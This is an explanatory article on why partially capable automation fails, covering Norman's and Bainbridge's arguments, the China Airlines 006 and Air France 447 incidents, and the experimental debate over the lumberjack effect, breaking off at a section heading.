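# Failures of partially capable automation compared with manual work and fully capable systems

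## What partially capable automation is

Partially capable automation is a machine or program that can carry out a task in ordinary conditions but cannot reliably recognise or handle exceptions. Examples include autopilots, satellite navigators, driver aids that steer a car along a motorway, and much office software. These systems usually work, so people leave the task to them, and somebody stays nearby in case they fail. Psychologists and engineers have argued since at least the late 1970s about whether this arrangement is safer than doing the work by hand, and whether a more capable machine would be safer still.

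Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist then at the University of California, San Diego, wrote *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989) for a Royal Society meeting, and it was published in 1990. He argued that the automation of his day had an "intermediate level of intelligence". It was powerful enough to take control away from people but not powerful enough to deal with every abnormality, so he thought designers should make it either less intelligent or more so. Norman was suggesting that improving automation can make things worse before it makes them better, whereas half an improvement normally brings roughly half the benefit. Some fifteen years after publication, he added on his web page for the paper that it was still relevant, especially now that automation was moving into cars.

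### The China Airlines 747

Norman's leading example is a China Airlines Boeing 747 that slowly lost power in its outer right engine in 1985. When an engine on one side fails, the aircraft turns towards that side. The autopilot corrected for this by larger and larger amounts until it reached its limit. The aircraft then rolled over and dived 31,500 feet. According to Norman, the crew had no time left to work out what was wrong.

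The US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) uses flight recorder data to describe what happened on Flight 006, which was carrying 274 people from Taipei to Los Angeles. The plane was cruising at 41,000 feet when one engine failed to speed up with the other three after a patch of turbulence. About a minute and a half later, that engine flamed out. The autopilot could move only the ailerons and spoilers, the wing surfaces that bank an aircraft. It could not use the rudder, the tail surface a pilot uses to counter a sideways pull directly, so it held the wings level by turning the control wheel to the left.

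| Time | Control wheel | Bank of the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | about 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | about 20° left | about 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | about 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | at or near the limit | level, and starting to roll right |
| 10:14:33 | 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20° left; the captain disconnects the autopilot | 64° right |

For well over a minute the aircraft held nearly steady, and almost the only changes in the cockpit were the movement of the wheel and the falling airspeed. After the captain disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft fell more than 10,000 feet in 33 seconds. It entered cloud, and the pilots could no longer tell which way up they were. The captain regained control only when he could see the horizon again, and he levelled off at about 9,500 feet. The dive tore large pieces off the tail, but only two people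 were seriously injured.

The investigators' account differs from Norman's on one important point: the crew knew about the engine failure, because the flight engineer had told the captain that the engine had flamed out. The NTSB concluded that the crew had "more than enough time" to react, since they did not lose control until more than three minutes after the engine lost thrust. Two earlier flights of the same aircraft that week had a similar fault, and those crews restarted the engine at a lower altitude and continued to their destinations. Under his training manual, the captain should have trimmed the rudder until the wheel was roughly centred and then disconnected the autopilot, but he made no rudder correction before the upset. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the captain's preoccupation with the malfunction and his failure to monitor the flight instruments, and listed over-reliance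 on the autopilot as a contributing factor.

A full investigation with recorder data is stronger evidence than a one-paragraph summary, so Norman's remark about time should be rejected. His mechanism still applies in a narrower form. The captain had plenty of information about the engine but no sense of how much correction the autopilot was applying. The Board argued that he would probably have noticed if he had been flying by hand, because he would have had to make the growing corrections himself. However, the instrument that showed the bank was right beside the airspeed dial he was staring at, and he did not look at it.

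A more capable autopilot could have used the rudder to counter the dead engine far more efficiently. It would also have had to start a descent, because at that weight the aircraft's long-range cruising altitude on three engines was 37,000 feet. Neither ability is unusual, but together they amount to handling an engine failure, which is a different task from keeping the wings level.

Norman described a thought experiment in which a captain hands control either to the autopilot or to the first officer, who flies by hand. From the captain's seat, both are a kind of automation. But the first officer, unlike the autopilot, would probably say something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more", which would be useful even if he didn't understand the problem.

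Norman supported this with a real incident from a report filed in 1987. An autopilot had turned the control wheel to hold an airliner level while fuel poured out of one wing. Nobody noticed the wheel until the second officer mentioned a fuel gauge reading that made no sense to him, and by the time the crew understood the problem, the aircraft was about 2,000 pounds out of balance. Norman later took part in an informal simulator re-run of the incident, in which the second officer missed the wheel again, although he had read the report.

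The thought experiment assumes a colleague who speaks up, but Norman knew that not all do. He also described a commuter aircraft that crashed on Cape Cod in 1979 with no automation involved. The captain had become incapacitated, possibly by a heart attack, and the first officer didn't find his silence unusual because the captain rarely answered anyway. In a United Airlines simulator study, captains pretended to be incapacitated during the approach, and a quarter of the aircraft hit the ground. Norman took this as proof that the problem is silence rather than automation. It also shows that a human partner is a less reliable safeguard than the thought experiment suggests. On Flight 006, the first officer did speak up about the airspeed and the bank, but he warned about the bank only at about the moment the captain disconnected the autopilot.

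### Bainbridge's ironies

Six years before Norman's paper, Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, examined the same problem by looking at the work that automation leaves to people. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about process industries, where operators monitor continuous production, with some examples from the flight deck. She begins with a designer who considers the human operator unreliable and wants to remove him. The designer automates whatever he can work out how to automate, which leaves the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not automate.

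Most of the work left to the operator is watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge concludes from Norman Mackworth's vigilance experiments that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the machine instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making the operator keep a written log does not help much either, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. More fundamentally, the operator cannot check the computer's decisions as it makes them, because the company installed it to decide faster and on more information than the operator can.

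Taking over from the automation is worse, because physical skills and the knowledge needed to diagnose a fault both fade without use. A once experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may now be inexperienced. He also lacks the up-to-date understanding of the process that comes from controlling it. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator summoned by an alarm doesn't have that time, yet he needs more skill than usual because something has probably gone wrong. Bainbridge also warns that the first automated plants relied on the skills of the former manual operators who monitored them, and that the next generation would never acquire those skills.

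Well before Norman, she also described what happened on Flight 006, where automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control. She recommended that automatic systems fail obviously.

The evidence available to Bainbridge was thin and mixed. In one study she cites, operators performed worse with a computer aid because they still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. In another, people controlled a single simple process better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit simulator. Strauch's 2017 tribute to her paper, also titled *Ironies of Automation*, adds an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people controlling a system by hand detected its failures better than people monitoring an automated version. This directly supports her claim about monitoring, but it isn't evidence of how often failures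 occur.

Bainbridge and Norman disagree about what progress will bring. Bainbridge thought that the more advanced the system, the more crucial the human contribution, and that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, might need the largest investment in operator training. On that view, every improvement short of full automation makes the operator's remaining job harder. Norman thought automation's problem was that it was not powerful enough. He accepted that a machine able to handle every possible situation would need no operator and no feedback. Bainbridge did not expect automation to get that far, partly because of cost and partly because the public would not accept risky systems with nobody in them.

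### The vocabulary, with a satnav

A car's satellite navigator can illustrate the terms that researchers use. It finds a good route on most days, but it cannot detect that a flood has covered a bridge.

Judgement means recognising that a case is unusual, that information is missing or wrong, or that one should ask before acting. The driver who sees the water and stops is using judgement. The manual baseline is how often she makes wrong turns with a paper map, and what kind. A fully capable system would handle the whole journey within its stated conditions, including floods, with no person standing by to intervene.

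The degree of automation is how much of the work a machine does, from gathering information to deciding and acting. A navigation system that shows the car's position on a map has a low degree of automation, one that suggests a route has a higher degree, and a car that drives the route itself has a higher degree still. Degree of automation is different from capability. A car that did all of the driving but had no means of recognising a flood would be highly automated but only partially capable.

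Situation awareness is a person's knowledge of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. For example, a driver knows that her fuel is low, the next station is forty miles away and she will not reach it. A person is out of the loop when she no longer controls a process directly and has lost track of what it is doing, like a passenger who wakes up and has to choose the next exit.

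Automation complacency is checking a machine too little because it has usually worked, as when a driver using navigation stops reading road signs. Automation bias is following a machine's advice, or relying on its lack of a warning, despite available evidence to the contrary. For example, a driver reads a sign that says the road is closed but drives on because the screen shows a clear route. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues tie each term to a kind of machine error, with wrong advice triggering automation bias and missing advice exposing complacency. This division is useful but imperfect, since a person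 may look at the evidence and still ignore it because the machine gave no warning.

Two more terms describe the person's role as a safeguard. The catch rate is the share of a machine's errors that the person checking it notices and corrects. A driver who catches and corrects seven of ten wrong directions from a navigation app has a catch rate of 70 percent. Skill loss is the decline of a person's ability at a task that a machine now usually does, as when a driver can no longer cross their own city without the app.

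### Two routes to failure

Harm can arise in two ways. Sometimes the machine acts wrongly, and harm follows even if the operator is fully alert and practised. At other times the machine works as designed, but the operator performs worse than she would have without it because she has lost track of the process, stopped checking or fallen out of practice.

Flight 006 was mostly a case of the person doing worse. The autopilot worked as designed, but the captain, who had coped with engine failures on eleven simulator flights during his initial training, failed to cope with a real one while the autopilot was flying. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes look different. *The ironies of ‘human factors’* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) describes software that took over and put the aircraft into a dive, and pilots who can hardly have trusted the software too much, because they did not know it existed.

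One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the accident would still have happened with a fully attentive and practised person at the controls. The answer is often uncertain, and many real cases mix the two, but the distinction matters for choosing remedies. Better displays and regular practice can help somebody whose attention or skill has declined. They help much less when a machine takes a wrong action faster than anyone can undo it, or when nobody is there.

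### Three explanations

Norman blamed the failures on a lack of feedback. Designers understandably leave feedback out because the automation doesn't need it, and the job looks finished once the device controls what it should. Adding alarms is a poor fix because each instrument has its own single threshold, and the crew soon has too many buzzers of doubtful reliability. If Norman is right, automation should do less harm once it keeps people properly informed, even if its abilities stay the same.

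Norman wrote that any competent programmer could make an autopilot report that it was correcting more than usual. But he recognised that the next problem would involve a different system and a slightly different anomaly, and in 1989 nobody knew how to build a machine that would comment sensibly on anomalies in general. To give such feedback well, a machine must recognise that something is odd, which is already a good part of judgement.

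Another explanation, common in human factors research (the study of how people work with machines), attributes the problem to the degree of automation itself. The more the machine does, the better performance is in routine operation and the worse it is when the machine fails, because the person keeps track of less of the process. Researchers have called this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls further. On this account, partial automation is not uniquely bad, since every increase in automation involves the same trade-off. Laboratory experiments give the idea some support, but Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that it applies to complex workplaces. They argue that simple and complex systems differ in kind, that complex ones are essentially unpredictable, and that designers cannot deduce from such experiments how people will perform in them.

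The remaining explanation is that the machine lacks judgement, and that neither more reporting nor a different division of tasks can make up for it. Hollnagel and Dekker supply much of the material for this view, though their subject is wider. They argue that human variability fills the gap between work as designers imagine it and work as people do it, and that engineers have wrongly treated it as a defect to remove. Their example is a study of anaesthetic teams who had to reconfigure a new monitoring system before every heart operation, so routinely that they came to call the result the "normal" screen. A machine that replaces such people also removes the adjustments they were making, including ones nobody had written down. If this is the main problem, a partially capable machine will do harm even with an attentive supervisor and a good display, and the harm should shrink as the machine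 gets better at recognising exceptions.

All three explanations fit Flight 006. An autopilot that announced its growing correction might have alerted the captain. With less automation, he would have been flying manually. An autopilot that could recognise an engine failure and respond to it would have used the rudder, or handed over control while the wings were still level. Distinguishing between the explanations requires cases where someone changed only one of three factors: the autopilot's feedback, the amount of automation, or the autopilot's capability.

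### Accident rates and fair comparisons

Norman's paper also contains the best argument against concluding that intermediate automation is the worst arrangement. He reports that the accident rate of modern aircraft had been falling for years, that the fall was highly correlated with the arrival of automation, and that most people thought automation was the cause. Fuel efficiency had also improved, and flights could keep to their schedules in bad weather. The correlation isn't proof, because much else about flying changed over those decades, but it is hard to reconcile with that conclusion if "worst" means the most accidents.

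A little arithmetic shows how both things can be true. Suppose a share *p* of all cases is unusual. Let people working by hand make errors at the rate *m₁* in ordinary cases and *m₂* in unusual ones, and let people working with the machine make them at the rates *a* and *b*. The machine increases the total number of errors only if

*p* × (*b* − *m₂*) > (1 − *p*) × (*m₁* − *a*)

Partially capable automation causes more errors than manual work when the errors it adds in unusual cases outnumber those it prevents in ordinary ones. In an invented example, people working by hand make errors in 2 percent of ordinary cases and 10 percent of unusual ones, while with the machine the rates are 0.5 percent and 40 percent. If one case in a hundred is unusual, the machine cuts the total error rate from about 2.1 percent to 0.9 percent, even though it makes errors in unusual cases four times as common.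 If one case in ten is unusual, it raises the total from 2.8 percent to about 4.5 percent. The totals are equal when roughly one case in twenty-one is unusual. This comparison counts all errors equally, although an error in an unusual case may destroy an aircraft and one in an ordinary case may cause a delay of a few minutes.

In his sentence about the intermediate level, Norman claims both that partially capable automation makes unusual cases worse and that it makes things worse overall. His evidence is three incidents, one of which involved no automation, and it is relevant only to the first claim. His own remarks about accident rates are evidence against the second, at least in aviation.

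Testing either claim requires comparing the same task under the same conditions when it is done by hand, with a partially capable machine, and with a fully capable one. Real comparisons seldom do this. People tend to switch a machine on when conditions are easy, so its record looks good next to a human record that includes difficult conditions. The manual baseline can also mislead because, as Bainbridge pointed out, people who learned the work by hand are better at it than people who have only watched a machine do it. Often the fully capable system does not exist yet, so its error rate is a guess. Accident files also leave out failures that did not end in accidents. The same 747 engine had lost thrust on two earlier flights, but we know this only from a few lines in a logbook, and only because a third flight nearly crashed into the Pacific.

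## Laboratory and simulator tests of how much to automate

Experiments can compare how people perform with and without automation, whereas an accident report cannot show how the same crew would have done without it. Some participants do a task by hand and others do the same task with automation, and the experimenter chooses when the automation goes wrong. Psychologists have run such experiments since the 1970s. The early ones only compared automation with no automation, but in the 1990s researchers began to vary how reliable the automation was and how much of the work it did.

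### Two experiments from the 1990s

In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh varied the reliability of an automatic routine that watched for engine malfunctions in a simple flight simulation on a personal computer. In half-hour sessions, volunteers did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand, and they were also supposed to catch the malfunctions the routine missed. For some volunteers, the routine's reliability stayed either high or low throughout. For the others, it switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about twenty minutes, volunteers whose routine had constant reliability were much worse at noticing its misses than those whose routine varied.

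When volunteers had nothing to do except watch for malfunctions, they were very efficient at catching the ones the automation missed, whether or not its performance was steady. So boredom can't be the whole explanation. People with three jobs gave their attention to the two that weren't automated, which is sensible as long as the automation misses nothing. The experiment compared steady automation with changeable automation, and the steady kind included a fairly poor routine as well as a good one. Strictly, then, it doesn't show that people relax because a machine is good, although it is sometimes interpreted that way.

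Two years later Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had people make navigation decisions with different amounts of help from an expert system, a program that reaches its recommendations by following rules. The program's role ranged from none, through giving advice, to deciding and acting alone. Then the program failed, and everyone had to decide unaided. People who had left more to the program took longer to decide and understood less of the situation. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from working out answers themselves to passively watching the program produce them.

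Many designers concluded that a medium amount of automation is best because it keeps the person involved. Endsley and Kiris had varied the program's share of the work, not how well it coped with abnormal conditions, so this conclusion doesn't contradict Norman's complaint about an intermediate level of intelligence.

### Scoring the degree of automation

To compare experiments on different tasks, researchers needed a common way to rank machines by how much they do. They usually divide a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. In a hospital, for example, one machine might flag abnormal symptoms, another combine them into a diagnosis, a third recommend a treatment, and an infusion pump deliver it.

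A machine can also do more or less of the work within each stage, and researchers call this amount its level. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) gives the example of an aid that helps pilots avoid collisions. At a low level of situation assessment, the aid displays all nearby traffic, and at a high level it displays only the aircraft that is probably the greatest threat. At a low level of decision support, it offers options such as climbing or turning left. At a high level, it tells the pilot to climb and sometimes carries out the manoeuvre itself.

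One machine has a higher degree of automation than another if it works at a higher level within the same stage, takes over a later stage, or covers more stages at higher levels. These rules don't rank some pairs, such as a machine that does all of the analysis but none of the deciding, compared with one that does a little of both. The scale also has no exact middle, because it ranks machines without measuring how far apart they are.

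Some practitioners have tried using levels of automation and given them up. Jamieson and Skraaning's *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* quotes a US aviation working group on several airlines that wrote explicit levels into their policies. The airlines found that pilots switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and flight management computer on and off independently, in combinations that don't fit an ordered scale, so they revised the policies to let pilots choose whatever combination suited the situation. At a petroleum engineers' workshop in 2014, a speaker asked whether anybody present was finding the levels useful for automating drilling, and nobody was. The scale can still be useful in experiments, where researchers can build two versions of an aid that differ in only one respect, but the results are harder to apply to a real cockpit.

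### The lumberjack effect

Researchers can use this scale to test the lumberjack effect. If it holds, each step up should improve routine performance but worsen performance after a failure. Each step should also reduce the operator's workload while the automation functions, and reduce the operator's situation awareness, which is the proposed reason for the worse performance after a failure.

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey tested the prediction by pooling 18 experiments, each of which had compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the researchers could not average them. Instead, they ranked the conditions within each experiment, giving two conditions the same rank if they did not differ statistically significantly. They then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings that runs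 from −1 to +1. It is roughly the share of pairs of conditions in which the more automated one scored higher, minus the share in which it scored lower.

| As the degree of automation rises | Experiments | Average tau | How the experiments divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 | 12 better, 3 no relation, 1 worse |
| Performance by hand after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 | 5 worse, 3 almost no relation, 1 better |
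| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 5 worse, 4 no relation, 2 better |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 | 6 lower, 4 no relation, 2 higher |

The routine benefit is the best supported of these results. If automation made no difference, an average this high would occur about once in 2,000 tries. The harm after a breakdown is less certain, with a p value of 0.03, and the loss of situation awareness is at the conventional threshold of 0.05. The published p value for workload is 0.056, but the reported test statistic (t = −1.28, from twelve experiments) corresponds to about 0.11, which is weaker evidence. All of these tests are one-tailed, so they count only departures in the predicted direction and are easier to pass than two-tailed tests.

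Tau also measures how consistently something gets worse, not by how much. An experiment could score −1 whether operators took a second longer to respond or crashed. A designer therefore can't use these figures to judge whether the routine benefit is worth the occasional bad failure.

The row on breakdowns covers only cases in which the automation stopped completely and the person had to resume the task by hand. If the machine gave wrong advice and the person followed it, the researchers counted that as a sign of lost situation awareness. But the partially capable machines that worried Norman mostly keep running while doing the wrong thing, or too little of the right thing, as the autopilot did on Flight 006. The evidence on that kind of failure is in the row with the weaker and more divided results.

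Onnasch and her colleagues also looked for the point on the scale where the trade-off becomes severe, and thought it lay between analysing information and choosing an action. A threshold there is plausible, because people remember an answer better when they have produced it themselves, and somebody who no longer chooses the actions loses that advantage. Six experiments compared automation on either side of this line, but only two of them measured performance after a breakdown, with an average tau of −0.90. The same Berlin group ran both, so the result should be tested again before it is used as the basis for a design rule.

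*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) reports an experiment with twelve professional pilots that gives the idea some support. In the partly automated condition, the computer located and identified a target, and the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. Pilots tracked worst when they did everything by hand, and they responded faster on a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation. The researchers concluded that pilots should keep the final decision. This result concerns alertness while the automation is working, so it doesn't show how well the pilots would have coped if the computer had picked the wrong target.

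The meta-analysis gives less support to the general advice that medium automation is best. Each increase in automation seemed to bring some benefit in routine operation and some risk after a failure, and the analysis found no level below which the benefit came without the risk.

### A robotic arm and an air traffic screen

Wickens describes an experiment that shows how such a failure comes about. Participants at the University of Michigan steered a simulated robotic arm towards a target in a simplified version of a NASA simulator. The arm can move in six ways, and the operator must combine three camera views to locate it. One condition was fully manual. In another, the computer drew a line along the correct path and the person steered. In the most automated condition, an autopilot followed the line while the person watched.

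The participants practised for several hours with automation that was always right, and then did seven trials. The automation was also right on the first six, and people were faster and more accurate the more automation they had. On the seventh, the computer had the wrong coordinates, so the orange line led into a table, and the hazard warning also failed. People who had been watching the autopilot handled this worst. Those who had been steering along the line got some of the benefit of automation on the routine trials, and their performance suffered very little when the line was wrong.

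The manual operators also received wrong coordinates on the seventh trial, so every group had unreliable information, and the groups differed in how much the computer did with it. The comparison therefore comes close to separating the effect of automation from the effect of bad data. A fully capable system would have detected that its path ran through a table. The experiment did not include one, but the first six trials, on which the automation made no mistakes, give a rough idea of how it would have performed.

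Wickens then asks whether better information can reduce the drop in performance when automation fails while keeping the benefit of automation. In a study led by Fitri Trapsilawati in Singapore, 48 people with air traffic control experience used an aid that recommended how to keep two aircraft apart. The usual radar screen shows aircraft from above, so controllers can't easily see whether one is climbing towards another. Half of the participants had an extra display that showed the airspace from the side. After several blocks in which the aid was always right, it recommended a manoeuvre that would have sent an aircraft into the path of another.

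The aid helped a good deal while it was right, but people did much worse the first time it was wrong. The side view reduced that loss substantially and slightly improved routine performance. People who had it also knew more about the state of the airspace when the researchers questioned them. This fairly directly supports Norman's view that missing information causes much of the harm, because the aid was no better at spotting the second aircraft and its share of the work was unchanged. The side view let controllers see the altitudes for themselves, without reporting how the aid was working or warning that anything was odd. Such a display is easier to build than the talkative autopilot Norman imagined, although it only helps if the designer has correctly guessed which information people will need.

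### The nuclear control room

Most of the participants in the 18 experiments were students, often with only a few hours of training. Jamieson and Skraaning identified the four experiments that used other participants. More automation worsened routine performance in one, had no observed effect in two, and improved it in the fourth, which tested airline pilots in a full simulator. Only one of the four, a study of air traffic controllers, measured manual performance after the automation failed, and it found no effect. These results are little evidence for using the lumberjack effect to guide the design of cockpits and power stations.

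Jamieson and Skraaning published their own data in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Eight licensed crews of three operators worked in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant control room. A computer system helped them carry out written procedures. Each crew did the steps by hand in one condition, and the system did progressively more of the work in three others.

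Each scenario began with a routine test of the pressure relief system, which took about half an hour. The crew opened and closed a series of valves, and one relief valve stuck open. The remedy was to close another valve that blocked the same line. Later there was a disturbance, such as a leak or an electrical fault, and then the reactor shut down automatically. Both events made the stuck valve a problem again, and the crew had to close the blocking valve quickly to avoid losing coolant.

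The researchers saw no sign that crews handled the fault worse with more automation, and workload did not change as the lumberjack model predicts. Situation awareness improved as automation increased, with the degree of automation accounting for about 30 percent of the variation in it. However, operators reported feeling more out of the loop as automation increased.

Balfe et al.'s *Impact of Automation* fits this more favourable picture. In a complex control environment, people reported less workload with more automation, both in normal running and during disruption, and performance varied least between people at the highest level of automation. Balfe et al. thought that a middle level might deliver much of the benefit at lower cost. As in the nuclear study, the automation itself was not necessarily wrong during disruption.

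### Was it a proper test?

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in 2020 with five objections in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. The most important was that a valve had failed while the automation kept working. There is no obvious reason why a working aid that helps people manage faults would make them worse at it. Wickens and colleagues argued that a test of the lumberjack effect would have required the procedure system to disappear without warning, suggest a wrong step, or fail to report a critical fault.

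They also objected to the measure of situation awareness. After each scenario, operators rated the importance of various process parameters, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of experts. An operator may know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. Their remaining objections were that eight crews might be too few to reveal a real difference, that the study had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance during the failure, and that Jamieson and Skraaning had dismissed the operators' own complaints.

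In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each objection and kept their sceptical conclusion. They accepted that statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect, may have been somewhat low, so they added comparable data from two more scenarios and reanalysed all the data together. They put the power of this larger analysis at 94 percent and still found no significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). This is a serious answer to the objection about power, but power is always calculated for an effect of some assumed size, and the analysis could still have missed smaller effects.

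By the strict standard, neither the stuck relief valve in the nuclear study nor the engine failure on Flight 006 counts as an automation failure, because the equipment broke while the automation worked as designed. Many real accidents begin this way. But the autopilot compensated for the dead engine and hid the problem, whereas the procedure software could not go on after the valve stuck open, because the plant no longer met the conditions for the next step. That is close to what Bainbridge wanted when she asked for automatic systems that fail obviously. The nuclear study may show that more automation is harmless when it stops at the right moment. This is a useful finding, but it differs from the claim that the trade-off disappears in complex work.

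Jamieson and Skraaning also seem to have classified the same null result in two different ways. When they previewed what appears to be the same experiment in 2018, they listed the result under performance in routine work. In their 2019 paper, they described it as performance during a failure and stated that they had not measured routine performance. Either description could fit a crew that meets a stuck valve while running a test procedure. But the lumberjack effect is a claim about the contrast between routine and failure performance, so an experiment that measures only one can test only half of the claim.

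In 2024, Endsley agreed with Jamieson and Skraaning that a stuck valve was representative of many real failures, but she endorsed the other four objections. She added that crews who had met one stuck valve would hardly be surprised by the next, and that people do not drift out of the loop when working through a checklist with no other task competing for their attention. Good displays might also have protected the crews. She noted that two of the other realistic studies were tiny, with six participants in one and three per condition in the other, and that their non-significant trends were in the direction of the lumberjack prediction. She interpreted a third study the same way because its 20 experienced air traffic controllers tended to do better by hand than with an unreliable aid, although that difference was not significant either (p = 0.14). She also cited a list of 26 automation-related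 aircraft accidents and incidents, and judged that people were out of the loop or had lost situation awareness in 58 percent of them.

Jamieson and Skraaning replied the same year that crews had not simply learned the trick. Some found the blocking valve, some tried less productive methods, and some never solved the problem. The crews also had plenty of competing work, because they had to deal with several developing faults at once. Jamieson and Skraaning had presented the conditions to each crew in random order. Endsley had also doubted the rise in situation awareness because the error bars overlapped, but that inference is a common mistake when the same people work in every condition.

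Their answers on competing work and the error bars are convincing. Their answer on surprise is only half convincing, since a crew can know that something is about to break without knowing how to fix it. Their answer on situation awareness is the least persuasive. They explained that their questionnaire grew out of an earlier method that tracked operators' eye movements, and that the eye-tracking scores had correlated with an established measure in two studies. But those correlations are evidence for the eye tracking, whereas the questionnaire asks people to remember, after the event, what was important.

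Endsley's list of accidents is good evidence that experienced operators in complex workplaces, not just students in laboratories, can lose track of an automated process. She wanted it to prove more, but it can't show that the chance of losing track rises with the degree of automation, because nobody counted the highly automated flights on which nothing went wrong.

The nuclear study shows that designers can't assume the lumberjack effect applies everywhere. Endsley describes the effect as a matter of probability that depends on displays, training and competing tasks. If she is right, designers can't use it to predict what will happen in a particular control room. Laboratory work has established the direction of the effect for fairly simple tasks, with more confidence about the routine benefits than about the harm after a failure. It remains uncertain whether professionals' performance suffers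 similarly when an aid is wrong without any obvious sign, and a test of eight crews with a stuck valve is too limited to settle this.

### How much the machine does and how good it is

Nearly all of this research varies how much the machine does, while Norman's claim was about how well the machine does it. The lumberjack effect is therefore only partly relevant to that claim. A very capable autopilot and a poor one can have the same degree of automation, and the meta-analysis would give them the same rank.

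From experiments that vary reliability, Wickens estimates that an aid improves people's performance if it is right more than about 75 percent of the time and worsens it if it is less reliable than that. Aids that warn air traffic controllers of possible conflicts are right about 70 to 80 percent of the time, and he thinks they are still worth having. If this estimate is right, performance does dip between having no machine and having a good one, as Norman's argument suggests, but the dip occurs with the least reliable aids. An aid that is right 90 percent of the time should already improve overall performance, even if people handle its errors badly.

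People's responses to the failure itself seem to vary differently with reliability. Earlier work on alarms suggested that the lumberjack pattern applies to reliability too, with people coping worse with a failure when the alarm is usually more reliable. A more reliable machine can therefore reduce total errors while making each of its own errors harder to catch. In that case, Norman would be right about unusual cases but not about the total number of errors.

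Reliability in a laboratory is also a crude proxy for an automated system's ability to handle exceptions. Experimenters usually scatter failures at random, so participants can learn only how often they happen. In real use, failures cluster in particular conditions. A driver may learn that a lane-keeping system works poorly in heavy rain and take over before it fails. Real operators should therefore be better than laboratory participants at anticipating failures they know about, but this experience doesn't help them with a failure nobody has seen before.

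Another problem is that failures are frequent in these experiments. The robotic arm failed on one trial in seven, and in one version of the air traffic experiment the aid was wrong on one trial in six. Researchers need rates like these to observe any failures in an afternoon. In terms of the earlier arithmetic, they measure how badly people do in unusual cases but choose the share of cases that are unusual. People also tend to miss the first failure and catch later ones more often, so an experiment with many failures will make the human backup look better than it would be in a job where the machine fails once in several years.

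## Two airliner failures: Air France 447 and the Boeing 737 MAX

Accident investigations can show how professionals cope with failures much rarer than those in experiments. In 2009, the autopilot of Air France Flight 447 disconnected in cruise, and two surprised co-pilots had to fly by hand. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, the automation stayed on and kept pushing the nose down because of a false sensor reading, while the pilots tried to hold it up.

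### The last minutes of Flight 447

Flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. Less than four hours later, the Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet in slightly turbulent cloud. The captain had just gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. The BEA, the French bureau that investigates air accidents, published its final report in 2012, after search teams recovered the flight recorders from the seabed.

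An aircraft measures its speed through the air with pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that register the pressure of the oncoming air. Ice crystals probably built up in the A330's probes faster than the heaters could clear them. The speed on the left-hand pilot's display fell from about 275 knots to 60, although the aircraft was still flying at normal cruising speed. Such blockages usually clear within a minute or two.

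The flight computers normally use the middle of three speed readings and reject any that differs too much from the other two. This works when one probe is faulty but not when several ice up together. When the readings diverged, the autopilot and automatic throttle disconnected, and the flight controls changed from "normal law" to "alternate law". A control law determines how the computers translate a pilot's sidestick inputs into movements of the wing and tail surfaces.

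In normal law, the computers limit the angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that angle becomes too steep, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. The limit prevents a stall even if the pilot holds the stick all the way back. On Flight 447, the change to alternate law removed this protection. It also changed how the aircraft rolled when the pilot moved the stick sideways, but it hardly changed the response when he pulled back.

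| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects, followed by the automatic throttle. One co-pilot takes control and pulls the nose up. The stall warning sounds twice, briefly. |
| 2:10:16 | The other co-pilot says "we've lost the speeds". |
| 2:10:36 | The left-hand speed display is correct again. The aircraft is at about 37,000 feet and climbing. |
| 2:10:51 | The stall warning begins to sound continuously. The pilot flying selects full power and keeps pulling up. |
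| about 2:11:42 | The captain returns. The warning stops after 54 seconds. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. |
| 2:14:28 | The recordings end. |

The engines and control surfaces responded correctly throughout. When the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft began to roll to the right, and the pilot flying overcorrected. He also pulled the nose up so far that the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute and lost speed. The BEA attributed the size of this first pull to shock. The blocked probes had also made the displays show a false altitude loss of about 300 feet, which he may have been trying to regain.

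The investigators could not establish why he kept pulling back on the stick. He may have been absorbed in levelling the wings, or half-consciously making a climb he had wanted to make before the emergency. Within a minute of the autopilot disconnecting, the aircraft was outside the range of speeds and angles in which it could fly normally.

### Control handed back without an explanation

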